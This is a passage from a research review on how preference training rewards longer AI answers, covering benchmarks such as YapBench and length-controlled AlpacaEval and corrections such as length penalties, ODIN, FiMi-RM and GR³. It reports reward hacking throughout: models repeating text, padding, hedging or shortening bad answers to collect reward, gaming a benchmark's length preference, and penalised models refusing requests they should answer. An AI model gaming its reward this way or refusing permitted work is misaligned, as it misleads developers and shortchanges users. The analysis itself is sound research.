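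Other results suggest that the preference data largely determines whether outputs get longer or shorter. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the preferred answers followed a 15-word template, and ordinary DPO made the model's outputs shorter. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on pairs where the larger model's answer was always labelled as preferred.

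Answers also get longer when people supply the preference labels. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on human preferences made answers 96 tokens longer in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer in one with 8 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that length exploitation isn't just a fault of separate reward models, since methods like DPO show similar shortcuts at higher training budgets.

### What the extra words contain

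Few studies have classified the text that training adds. Much of the evidence is sample answers, and Park and colleagues chose theirs from comparisons that ordinary DPO had lost, so these samples cannot show how common each fault is.

In the clearest measured case, a model learned to repeat itself. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a run that rewarded a model for writing text to which the starting model assigned high probability. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the proportion of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it scored well, but the answers' quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. But that reward didn't come from human preferences, and a reward model trained on preferences may well penalise such obvious repetition.

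Hedging can also raise a score. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite users' queries for a video search engine. The model learned to append clauses that mentioned several things the user might be looking for, because the system that scored relevance gave some credit for matching words. In one of Park and colleagues' samples, a parent worries that frequent baths might strip the oils from a one-year-old's skin. The DPO model agrees that children should bathe only when they need to, then adds a recommendation to bathe young children more often, which leaves the parent less sure what to do.

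Other additions are off topic. In another of their samples, someone who needs to move couches and beds asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul truck. The starting model's answer is "No." The DPO model's answer is "yes and no", followed by a discussion of buying a driver's manual, the environment and plastic packaging, with no mention of needing a driving licence. The longer answer therefore gives too much information by Grice's standards but omits what the person most needs to know.

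Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. One Reddit post in the same samples is by a woman who has been married for 17 years, but the DPO model's summary says she has a boyfriend of two years. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each additional claim carries some risk of error. In its runs, a checklist of criteria determined the reward, and answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. These are only correlations, but they fit the earlier point that a speaker who is rewarded for every new fact and not penalised for length has no reason to stop adding facts.

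Some of the added text is useful. In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, someone making Italian ice at home asks whether they need an ice shaver. The starting model says yes and explains why. The trained policy adds that a blender or food processor will also work, which is like offering iced coffee to a customer who asked for iced tea. In another, the starting model answers a multiple-choice question about magnets incorrectly, while the trained policy answers it correctly and then gives a long, partly muddled explanation of the other options.

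*How2Everything* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write instructions for everyday procedures. When training did not reward keeping to a reference length, the model's instructions were a third longer and scored 54.4 instead of 43.5. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity hacking, but fuller instructions can also be easier to follow. Researchers could test whether these were by asking people to carry out the procedures using each version.

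## Length in deployed assistants and public rankings

Most of the training runs described so far produced research models that the public never used. Released assistants are harder to study because their developers rarely publish their reward models or preference data. But anyone can send an assistant a question and measure the length of its answer. To judge whether the answer is too long, researchers mostly choose questions for which a short answer is clearly sufficient.

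### YapBench

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test of this kind called YapBench. It has 304 English prompts of three kinds:

- 60 prompts that are too vague to answer, such as "..." or "42"
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*
- 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file

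For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that a typical user would still find correct, clear and sufficient. The baseline for *1984* is "George Orwell", and the one for "..." is "Could you clarify your question?" An answer's score is how many characters longer it is than the baseline. The padded egg answer would score 253 against the short one. For each model, the researchers took the median score on each of the three kinds of prompt and averaged the medians.

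They tested 62 models, some with and without a reasoning mode, for 76 entries in all. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Average | Vague prompts | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
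| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The most verbose model wrote about 60 times as much surplus text as the most concise one. The median entry scored about 274, slightly more than the padded egg answer did.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, had the lowest score, so chatbots differ in how much they overwrite. Borisov and colleagues also report that newer models tend to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between score and release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores can't show how current assistants behave.

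Models padded different kinds of answers. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but a lot when the prompt was vague, while GPT-4 Turbo put most of its extra text around code. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the number's meanings in science fiction, chemistry, baseball and computing. It would have done better to ask what the user wanted.

Reasoning modes had no consistent effect on the visible answer. Turning reasoning on barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it halved DeepSeek V3.2's score and tripled the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

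A high YapBench score doesn't always mean verbosity, because the benchmark uses the same baseline for beginners and experienced programmers. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, explained its output and listed some variations. An experienced programmer would find this tedious, but a beginner might be grateful.

The researchers also didn't check whether answers were correct, reasoning that almost any model could get these questions right. That is reasonable for the core answer but not for what follows it. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter than Mercury.

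### What the surplus contains

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, classified the contents of answers by hand. They gave 12 models mostly factual questions from five datasets and compared the models' answers with reference answers, mostly written by people. On questions from Bing searches, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 128 tokens and GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 40, while the reference answers averaged 23.

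Two of the researchers then marked up 500 answers from ten of the models, sorting the text into six categories.

| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | A remark about recipes, after naming Columbus | 18% |
| Explanation | The steps in adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
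| Conversation | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant text | A closing summary of the answer | about 2% |

(The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others.)

Pleasantries like "Great question!" are the easiest padding to notice, but they made up only about a twentieth of the text. Additional information and explanations together made up about a third. Their value depends on the reader, as with the sentence about boiling eggs at altitude, so nobody can tell whether they are unnecessary without knowing who asked.

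The figure of 18% irrelevant text probably overstates the problem in good assistants, because much of that text came from Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which often kept writing for over a thousand tokens after a simple question. In answers from the GPT models, most of the text was the minimal answer. The categories were also sometimes hard to tell apart, and the two researchers disagreed most often about what counted as redundant.

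Poddar and colleagues found that models from the same family had similar mixtures whatever their size, and suggest that training matters more than size. Newer models added more information and explanation than older ones. But an assistant may have learned to write long answers from the examples it imitated, from a reward model or from preference pairs, and these measurements can't show which. To find out, researchers would need copies of the same model from before and after each stage of training. YapBench does rule out style instructions as a cause, because its researchers sent each prompt without any. Companies may include such instructions in their own apps, so people using those apps may see answers of a different length.

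### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

If judges favour long answers, a developer can climb a public ranking by making its model write more. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and compares its answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. A model's score is the average probability that the judge prefers its answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to manipulate. They told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its score against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the score fell to 22.9%.

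Their correction starts by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The logistic function is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the model and the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. To calculate the corrected score, the researchers set $\Delta L$ to zero and average the resulting probabilities.

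Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, and $\phi$ is 0.6. The formula gives it a 61% chance of winning if its answer is one standard deviation longer, and a 64% chance if its answer is two standard deviations longer. Without the length term, both chances would be 50%.

With the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the researchers asked it for concise or detailed answers. The ranking of other models changed considerably.

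| Model | Length relative to baseline | Score before → after | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8 → 30.2 | up 20 |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 17.2 → 28.2 | up 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0 → 40.4 | up 5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat (PairRM version) | 107% | 31.2 → 28.8 | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral (DPO, best of 16) | 128% | 34.9 → 30.0 | down 8 |

Open models trained with human feedback had the biggest losses. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that those models had exploited AlpacaEval's preference for length. This is one of the few results that link the length of a released model's answers to its training, but it is only a pattern in a ranking.

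The corrected ranking also agreed better with the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The arena didn't yet correct for length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge valued length more than the voters did, but it can't show that the voters gave length the right weight.

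The method assumes that the effect of length is separate from quality. It estimates this effect, $\phi$, by checking whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are longer. If the model wrote more on those instructions because it had more useful things to say, the correction would still remove some of the credit. For example, an assistant could lose points for mentioning altitude only to cooks in La Paz, where altitude affects cooking.

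Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this weakness by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, while leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then won at equal length and lost when its answers were short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The model's score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still over three times the fair score for those answers.

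### Votes in the Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and markdown (formatting such as headings and lists), and it concluded that style strongly affects how models rank.

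The arena's correction, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model and ranks models by what those terms don't explain. Suppose two models are equally good, but the wordier one wins 55% of the votes because of its length. On the Elo scale, which the arena borrowed from chess, that puts it about 35 points ahead. Once a length term accounts for those extra wins, the two models tie.

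Style control, like the correction in AlpacaEval, can wrongly discount longer answers that win because they are better. If it uses one number for the value of length in every vote, it also treats a visitor who wanted a tutorial like one who wanted a single figure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena, as the site is now called, describes that analysis as observational and warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

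Even with these problems, the votes contain information that a hired rater's labels don't. The voter wrote the prompt, so she knows why she asked, what she already knew and whether the answer's third paragraph told her anything new. She also spends her own time reading the answer. In the café example, she would be the customer, whose needs a hired rater has to guess.

The votes therefore help test whether raters favour longer answers only because they are judging on behalf of strangers. Style strongly affects votes in the arena, which suggests that other causes contribute. This evidence is indirect, though, because the finding combines length with formatting and doesn't show whether voters favour length less than hired raters do.

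Many visitors may also type prompts just to test the models, and these visitors need the answer no more than a hired rater does. Even those who need the answer vote before they have used it. Dubois and colleagues note that arena voters may respond to surface features and overlook qualities that are harder to check, such as whether an answer is true.

### Does asking for brevity make answers more accurate?

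Two studies seem to disagree about whether asking models to be brief makes their answers more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that it raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. The AI testing company Giskard found that it led models to repeat more falsehoods.

Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these problems. Hakim then told four large models to answer those 115 briefly, for example by using under 50 words for a mathematical solution. Their median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, accuracy was 61.7%, so a little explanation seems to have helped.

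The headline gain applies only to problems that Hakim selected because large models did badly on them, which left those models plenty of room to improve. Hakim didn't test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where a loss of 2.2 percentage points would cancel the gain. Hakim also describes the improvement as an upper bound, partly because the four models were especially prone to over-explaining.

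The instructions also changed more than length. On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief one also told the model to reply with a letter. Hakim's program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so some of the gain may have come from clearer formatting. On the reading questions, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", brevity didn't narrow the gap between large and small models. Formatting is less likely to explain why the large models overtook the small ones in mathematics, but there were only 13 mathematics problems.

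Hakim suggests that preference training taught large models to over-explain, but didn't test this. The paper lists one of the four models as a base version, which normally means a model that hasn't had such training.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) describe Giskard's test of how language models handle questions with false premises. They based the questions on satirical articles and similar material. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country did, so a good answer should reject the premise. They gave 17 models 876 such prompts in English, French and Spanish. About half had neutral instructions, and the rest asked for a short answer. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each model had presented the satire as fact. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to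 20%.

In Giskard's own summary of the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) explains that correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. That is often true, but these questions didn't require a full correction. The judges were told to also accept an answer in which the model said it wasn't aware of any such event, and "I know of no such plan" is only six words. More likely, the request for a few words made the models treat the question as one with a short factual answer, such as the name of a country, though Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test the cause.

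The two studies are compatible because they used very different questions. Hakim's problems had correct answers that a longer response could lead a model to abandon, while most of Giskard's questions required the model to challenge them. Hakim also chose problems where unrestricted answers had been wrong. Neither set resembles the usual mix of questions people ask, so neither study shows how brevity would affect an assistant's overall accuracy.

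Both studies also used mainly models without hidden reasoning. These models work out their answers in the text the user reads, so an instruction to be brief also leaves them less room to reason. A model that reasons separately might lose less accuracy when it writes a short answer.

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, found that the relation between length and accuracy also depends on how a model receives information. They asked models 300 questions about pictures that could be split into layers, such as the background and each object. The models received this information either in a single turn or in pieces over several turns. The researchers sorted each model's replies into five equal groups by length. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of 11 open models.

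| Evidence arrived | Shortest replies | Short | Middle | Long | Longest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one turn | 55.8 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Over several turns | 49.3 | 48.4 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 41.0 |

Medium-length replies were the most accurate when the model received all the evidence at once, but accuracy fell steadily with length when the evidence arrived in pieces. Teja and colleagues suggest that a model with all the evidence can use extra words to describe the scene and check how objects relate, while a model with only part of it mostly hedges. They therefore advise against penalising length everywhere.

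The researchers did not set the lengths of these replies, however, and harder questions may have drawn longer ones. The replies were also very short for a chatbot. The models' first attempts averaged 86 characters when the researchers revealed a question in pieces, and 18 when they gave the whole question at once.

The two newest models in the study also differed in how their accuracy varied with reply length. With the evidence in one turn, GPT-5.6-Luna was most accurate in its shortest replies, at 75.8%, and least accurate in its longest, at 62.2%. Gemini-3.7-Flash was least accurate in its shortest replies, at 81.5%, and reached 89.8% in its second-longest group.

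## Length penalties and other corrections

The most direct way to stop a policy from writing too much is to subtract from its reward for every token. Other corrections change the training pairs, the reward model, the loss or the way the algorithm compares answers. Most of them shorten answers, but it is much harder to show that they remove a bias without damaging something else. One experiment suggests that a simple length penalty can make a model less accurate and more overconfident.

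### A fixed deduction per token

If a reward model gives an unearned bonus of $w$ for each token, a developer can subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda L(y),$$

where $L(y)$ is the answer's length. In the earlier calculation, the bonus lengthened the average answer by $w\sigma^2/\beta$. With the penalty, the shift becomes $(w-\lambda)\sigma^2/\beta$, which is zero when $\lambda$ equals $w$.

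$\lambda$ is hard to set correctly. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the KL coefficient is 0.04, an error of 0.001 in $\lambda$ changes the average length by about 62 tokens. Optimization magnifies a small error in the penalty just as it magnifies a small bias in the reward. If $\lambda$ is too high, the policy writes shorter answers than the reader wants.

The formula also assumes that each token adds the same bonus, but the reward curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted was steep for short answers and nearly flat for long ones. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 300-token answer would get an unearned bonus of 1, but a penalty of 0.01 per token would deduct 3.

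Singhal and colleagues tried a fixed penalty in their early study. Lamparth and colleagues describe a later test by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who used the same penalty with three newer models and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policy still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the model refused requests it should have answered. Miao's team gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

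### Changing the training pairs

Developers can instead balance the preference data so that longer answers win as often as they lose. When Singhal and colleagues did this, reward-model accuracy fell on all three of their datasets. Simulated raters preferred the policy trained with the new reward model to the ordinary one 57% of the time on Stack but only 44% on RLCD. On WebGPT, training failed to optimize the reward.

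Yuyan Bu and colleagues later balanced the WebGPT data again and lost only 3.2 points of accuracy. But the resulting policy wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before training, and GPT-4o judged its answers worse than the ordinary policy's 45% of the time and better 25% of the time. Balancing assumes that longer answers should win half the time. If they should win 55% of the time because they contain more of what people need, training on balanced data makes the reward model undervalue them.

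A gentler approach also trains the reward model on *counterfactual pairs*, which are answers that differ in only one respect. Some pairs have similar content but different lengths, like the two egg answers. Others have similar lengths but different content, such as "Six minutes, starting from boiling water" and "Six hours, starting from boiling water". A reward model can't get both kinds right from length alone.

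Hyeonji Kim and colleagues used such pairs to train a reward model for a policy with 3 billion parameters. The policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 19.0 to 37.2, and its answers became shorter. This is one of the larger gains in the literature, but it comes from one small model. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that the check on the reward model itself used only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would have received a perfect score.

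The method depends on rewriting an answer without changing its content. Language models often add facts when asked to lengthen a text, as happened in the controlled tests. If the longer version is then labelled as no better in the training data, the reward model learns to ignore the added facts.

### A separate head for length

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or *heads*, whose sum predicts the preference:

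$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y).$$

Training pushes the length head $r_L$ to correlate with answer length and the quality head $r_Q$ not to. The length head is meant to capture the part of people's preferences that length explains, leaving the rest to $r_Q$. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

ODIN treats everything that rises with length as length bias. If longer answers tend to contain more useful facts, the quality head can't fully reward those facts without its score correlating with length, so some of the credit for them goes to the length head, which the developer discards.

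In the original study, the quality head's correlation with length fell almost to zero, and ODIN policies outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. Attempts to reproduce these results have been less successful. Bu's team found no advantage over an ordinary policy, although they compared answers of different lengths. In Kim's experiments, ODIN scored 12.2 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval, against 19.0 for the ordinary policy. But the model had scored 17.0 before this training, so the ODIN run may simply have failed.

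Zhao and colleagues also trained an ODIN reward model to compare with their own method, FiMi-RM. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people on Anthropic's preference data.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

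ODIN hardly changed the gap between the last two columns, while FiMi-RM nearly closed it.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

FiMi-RM starts with an ordinary, biased reward model. A small network learns to predict the model's scores from length alone, fitting a curve rather than a straight line. The reward model then trains further on the preference pairs, with an added loss that penalises any correlation between its scores and the curve. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so that the curve is refitted as the bias changes.

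FiMi-RM's nearly equal accuracies don't prove that it gives length the right weight. It chose the longer answer about 55% of the time, by the same estimate that gave 59% for people and 64% for the standard reward model. Favouring longer answers less than people do is an improvement if people's extra preference was a mistake, but not if the longer answers were better.

The accuracy loss was smaller in the published version, at under one point according to Lamparth and colleagues. They also report that policies trained or selected with FiMi-RM gave shorter answers and scored higher on the length-corrected AlpacaEval in all seven settings.

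A cheaper method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores afterwards. Zeyu Huang and colleagues collect scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve $f$ to the average score at each length, and subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(L(y)).$$

This *post-hoc calibration* needs no training and can account for a length bias that levels off. It raised accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. When Huang's team used the corrected scores to label data for DPO, length-corrected AlpacaEval scores rose by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

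The method assumes that an answer's true quality has nothing to do with its length. It also fits one curve to answers from many prompts, which can introduce a bias against longer answers even if the reward model has no length bias. Suppose answers to factual questions average 50 words and score about 1, tutorials average 500 words and score about 4, and length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same prompt. The curve still rises by 3 points between 50 and 500 words, so after the correction, a 600-word tutorial will score lower than an equally good 400-word one.

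### A length term in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the loss. If people's preferences reflect a reward that includes a bonus of $\alpha$ per token, and the policy should optimize that reward without the bonus, the probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected one $y_l$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

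$$z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(L(y_w)-L(y_l)\big).$$

The last term attributes part of the preference to length. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer, that term alone predicts a 60% chance that it wins, so the policy needs to change less to fit the label. When the shorter answer wins, the policy has to change more.

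This made answers shorter but didn't reliably improve their quality. On Reddit summaries with $\beta$ at 0.05, both penalty strengths that Park and colleagues tried lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. They described the drop as statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither assessment accounts for how much results vary between runs. In most other settings, the win rate barely changed.

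The penalty also left much of the link between length and the implicit reward intact. In 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers, compared with 30–46% without a penalty.

### Rescaling reward within a group

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), from Li and colleagues, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer than others to the same prompt:

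$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,L/\bar{L}}.$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the answers the policy has just written to that prompt. A request for a tutorial therefore gets a larger length allowance than a request for a cooking time, provided the policy already writes longer answers for tutorials.

For the same increase in length, multiplying the reward by a length factor takes more from a good answer than from a poor one. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, doubling an answer from average length lowers the factor from 0.75 to 0.60. A good answer with a reward of 0.9 loses about 0.135, while a poor answer with a reward of 0.1 loses only 0.015. Under a fixed deduction, both would lose the same amount, so a policy could collect easy reward by making bad answers short. Li and colleagues found that policies did this. With every subtracted penalty they tried, answers shrank quickly and task performance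 suffered.

The method requires non-negative rewards. If an answer's reward were −1, the smaller multiplier for a longer answer would bring it closer to zero, so the policy would gain by writing more. For chat, the researchers avoided this by comparing each answer's reward-model score with a reference answer's and converting the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

They also needed an $\alpha$ that would not discourage good answers. An answer with the group's top reward and average length should still score at or above the group's average after rescaling, so they tested several values early in training and kept the largest one for which this was almost always true.

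| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 → 92.8 | 1,171 → 1,178 | 50.2 → 55.8 | 778 → 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 → 85.9 | 1,139 → 1,377 | 40.1 → 44.1 | 737 → 859 |

GR³ produced the best results of any correction discussed here. Ordinary training had doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers, but with GR³ the score rose further while the length hardly changed. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose too.

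The penalty behind these results was tiny. In the chat runs, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling an average answer's length reduced its reward by about 0.13%. It probably worked because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so even this penalty can determine which of several almost equally good answers the policy learns from.

GR³ still doesn't account for the reader's purpose. If eight answers to the cook in La Paz have similar rewards, the ones that mention altitude lose a little reward for being longer. Li and colleagues measured the length and overall quality of chat answers, but not whether the policies' answers became more confident or less hedged.

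### A penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when removing one bias from a reward moves the optimization pressure onto another feature. To look for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, the same one Li's team used for chat. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

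They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on trivia questions that required a written answer. For each trivia answer, the model also gave a probability that the answer was correct. The last row of the table gives the chance that a correct answer received a higher probability than a wrong one, where random probabilities would give 0.50.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
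|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong, stated slightly higher confidence and became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. None of them occurred in the runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them.

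Most of the growth in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Extra wrong answers account for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 0.04. The accuracy figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

This run had very little length inflation to correct, since ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. The smaller penalty brought the average back to about its original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against an excessive penalty than against a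 mild one.

### Removing a bias or moving it

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. They check for changes in true quality and in any other spurious features.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
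| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the penalty of 8 in the bottom right cell because trivia accuracy fell and stated confidence rose. They use another label for corrections whose outcome depends on which data the developer used to estimate the bias.

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always tell these outcomes apart. The proof uses a simple model in which answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy. True quality depends only on accuracy, but the reward model also pays for length and confidence:

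$$r = a\,(\text{length}) + b\,(\text{confidence}) + w\,(\text{accuracy}).$$

The correction subtracts the length term. If the features have a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, each with a variance of 1, the corrected reward changes the trained policy's average confidence and true quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\sigma\,a\,w}{\beta},$$

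where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and $\sigma$ is the correlation between length and accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

For example, if $a = 0.2$, $w = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the same correction to the same reward model has four outcomes, depending on the starting model.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
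|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | Overcorrection |

In all four cases, a fixed test set contains the same answers and the two reward models give them the same scores, so any measure based on those scores must give the same result each time. Adding more test answers or knowing each answer's true quality doesn't help, because the outcome depends on a starting model that the test leaves out.

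Tests that use only rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction doubles every score, the rankings stay the same, but the effect on the policy is equivalent to halving $\beta$. When $\beta$ was 0.1, the gap between the two egg answers multiplied the odds by 55. Doubling the scores would raise that factor to about 3,000.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can't guarantee success, but such tests may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting answers at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. The theorem also doesn't establish how often substitution happens. It doesn't apply directly when the test answers come from the model the developer is about to train, because changing the starting model would then change the test.

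The labels can also make a correction look slightly worse than it is. In the bottom row of the last table, the correction removes exactly the unearned bonus for length. Quality falls only because that bonus had been pushing the policy towards longer answers that also happened to be more accurate. A developer could recover the accuracy here by lowering $\beta$, without restoring the length bias.

A second theorem shows that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by using each reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring true quality and the other spurious features in each set of answers. This is sound but demanding, because someone has to measure true quality and list the features in advance. For example, a developer who tracks confidence and flattery may still miss a shift towards unnecessary refusals.

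### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues tried two published corrections on five reward models. One was Huang's post-hoc calibration, and the other was the method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction from a reward model's internal state. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

Calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows each reward model's correlation within prompts and how often the corrected choice beat the original one on the length-corrected AlpacaEval.

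| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate: calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
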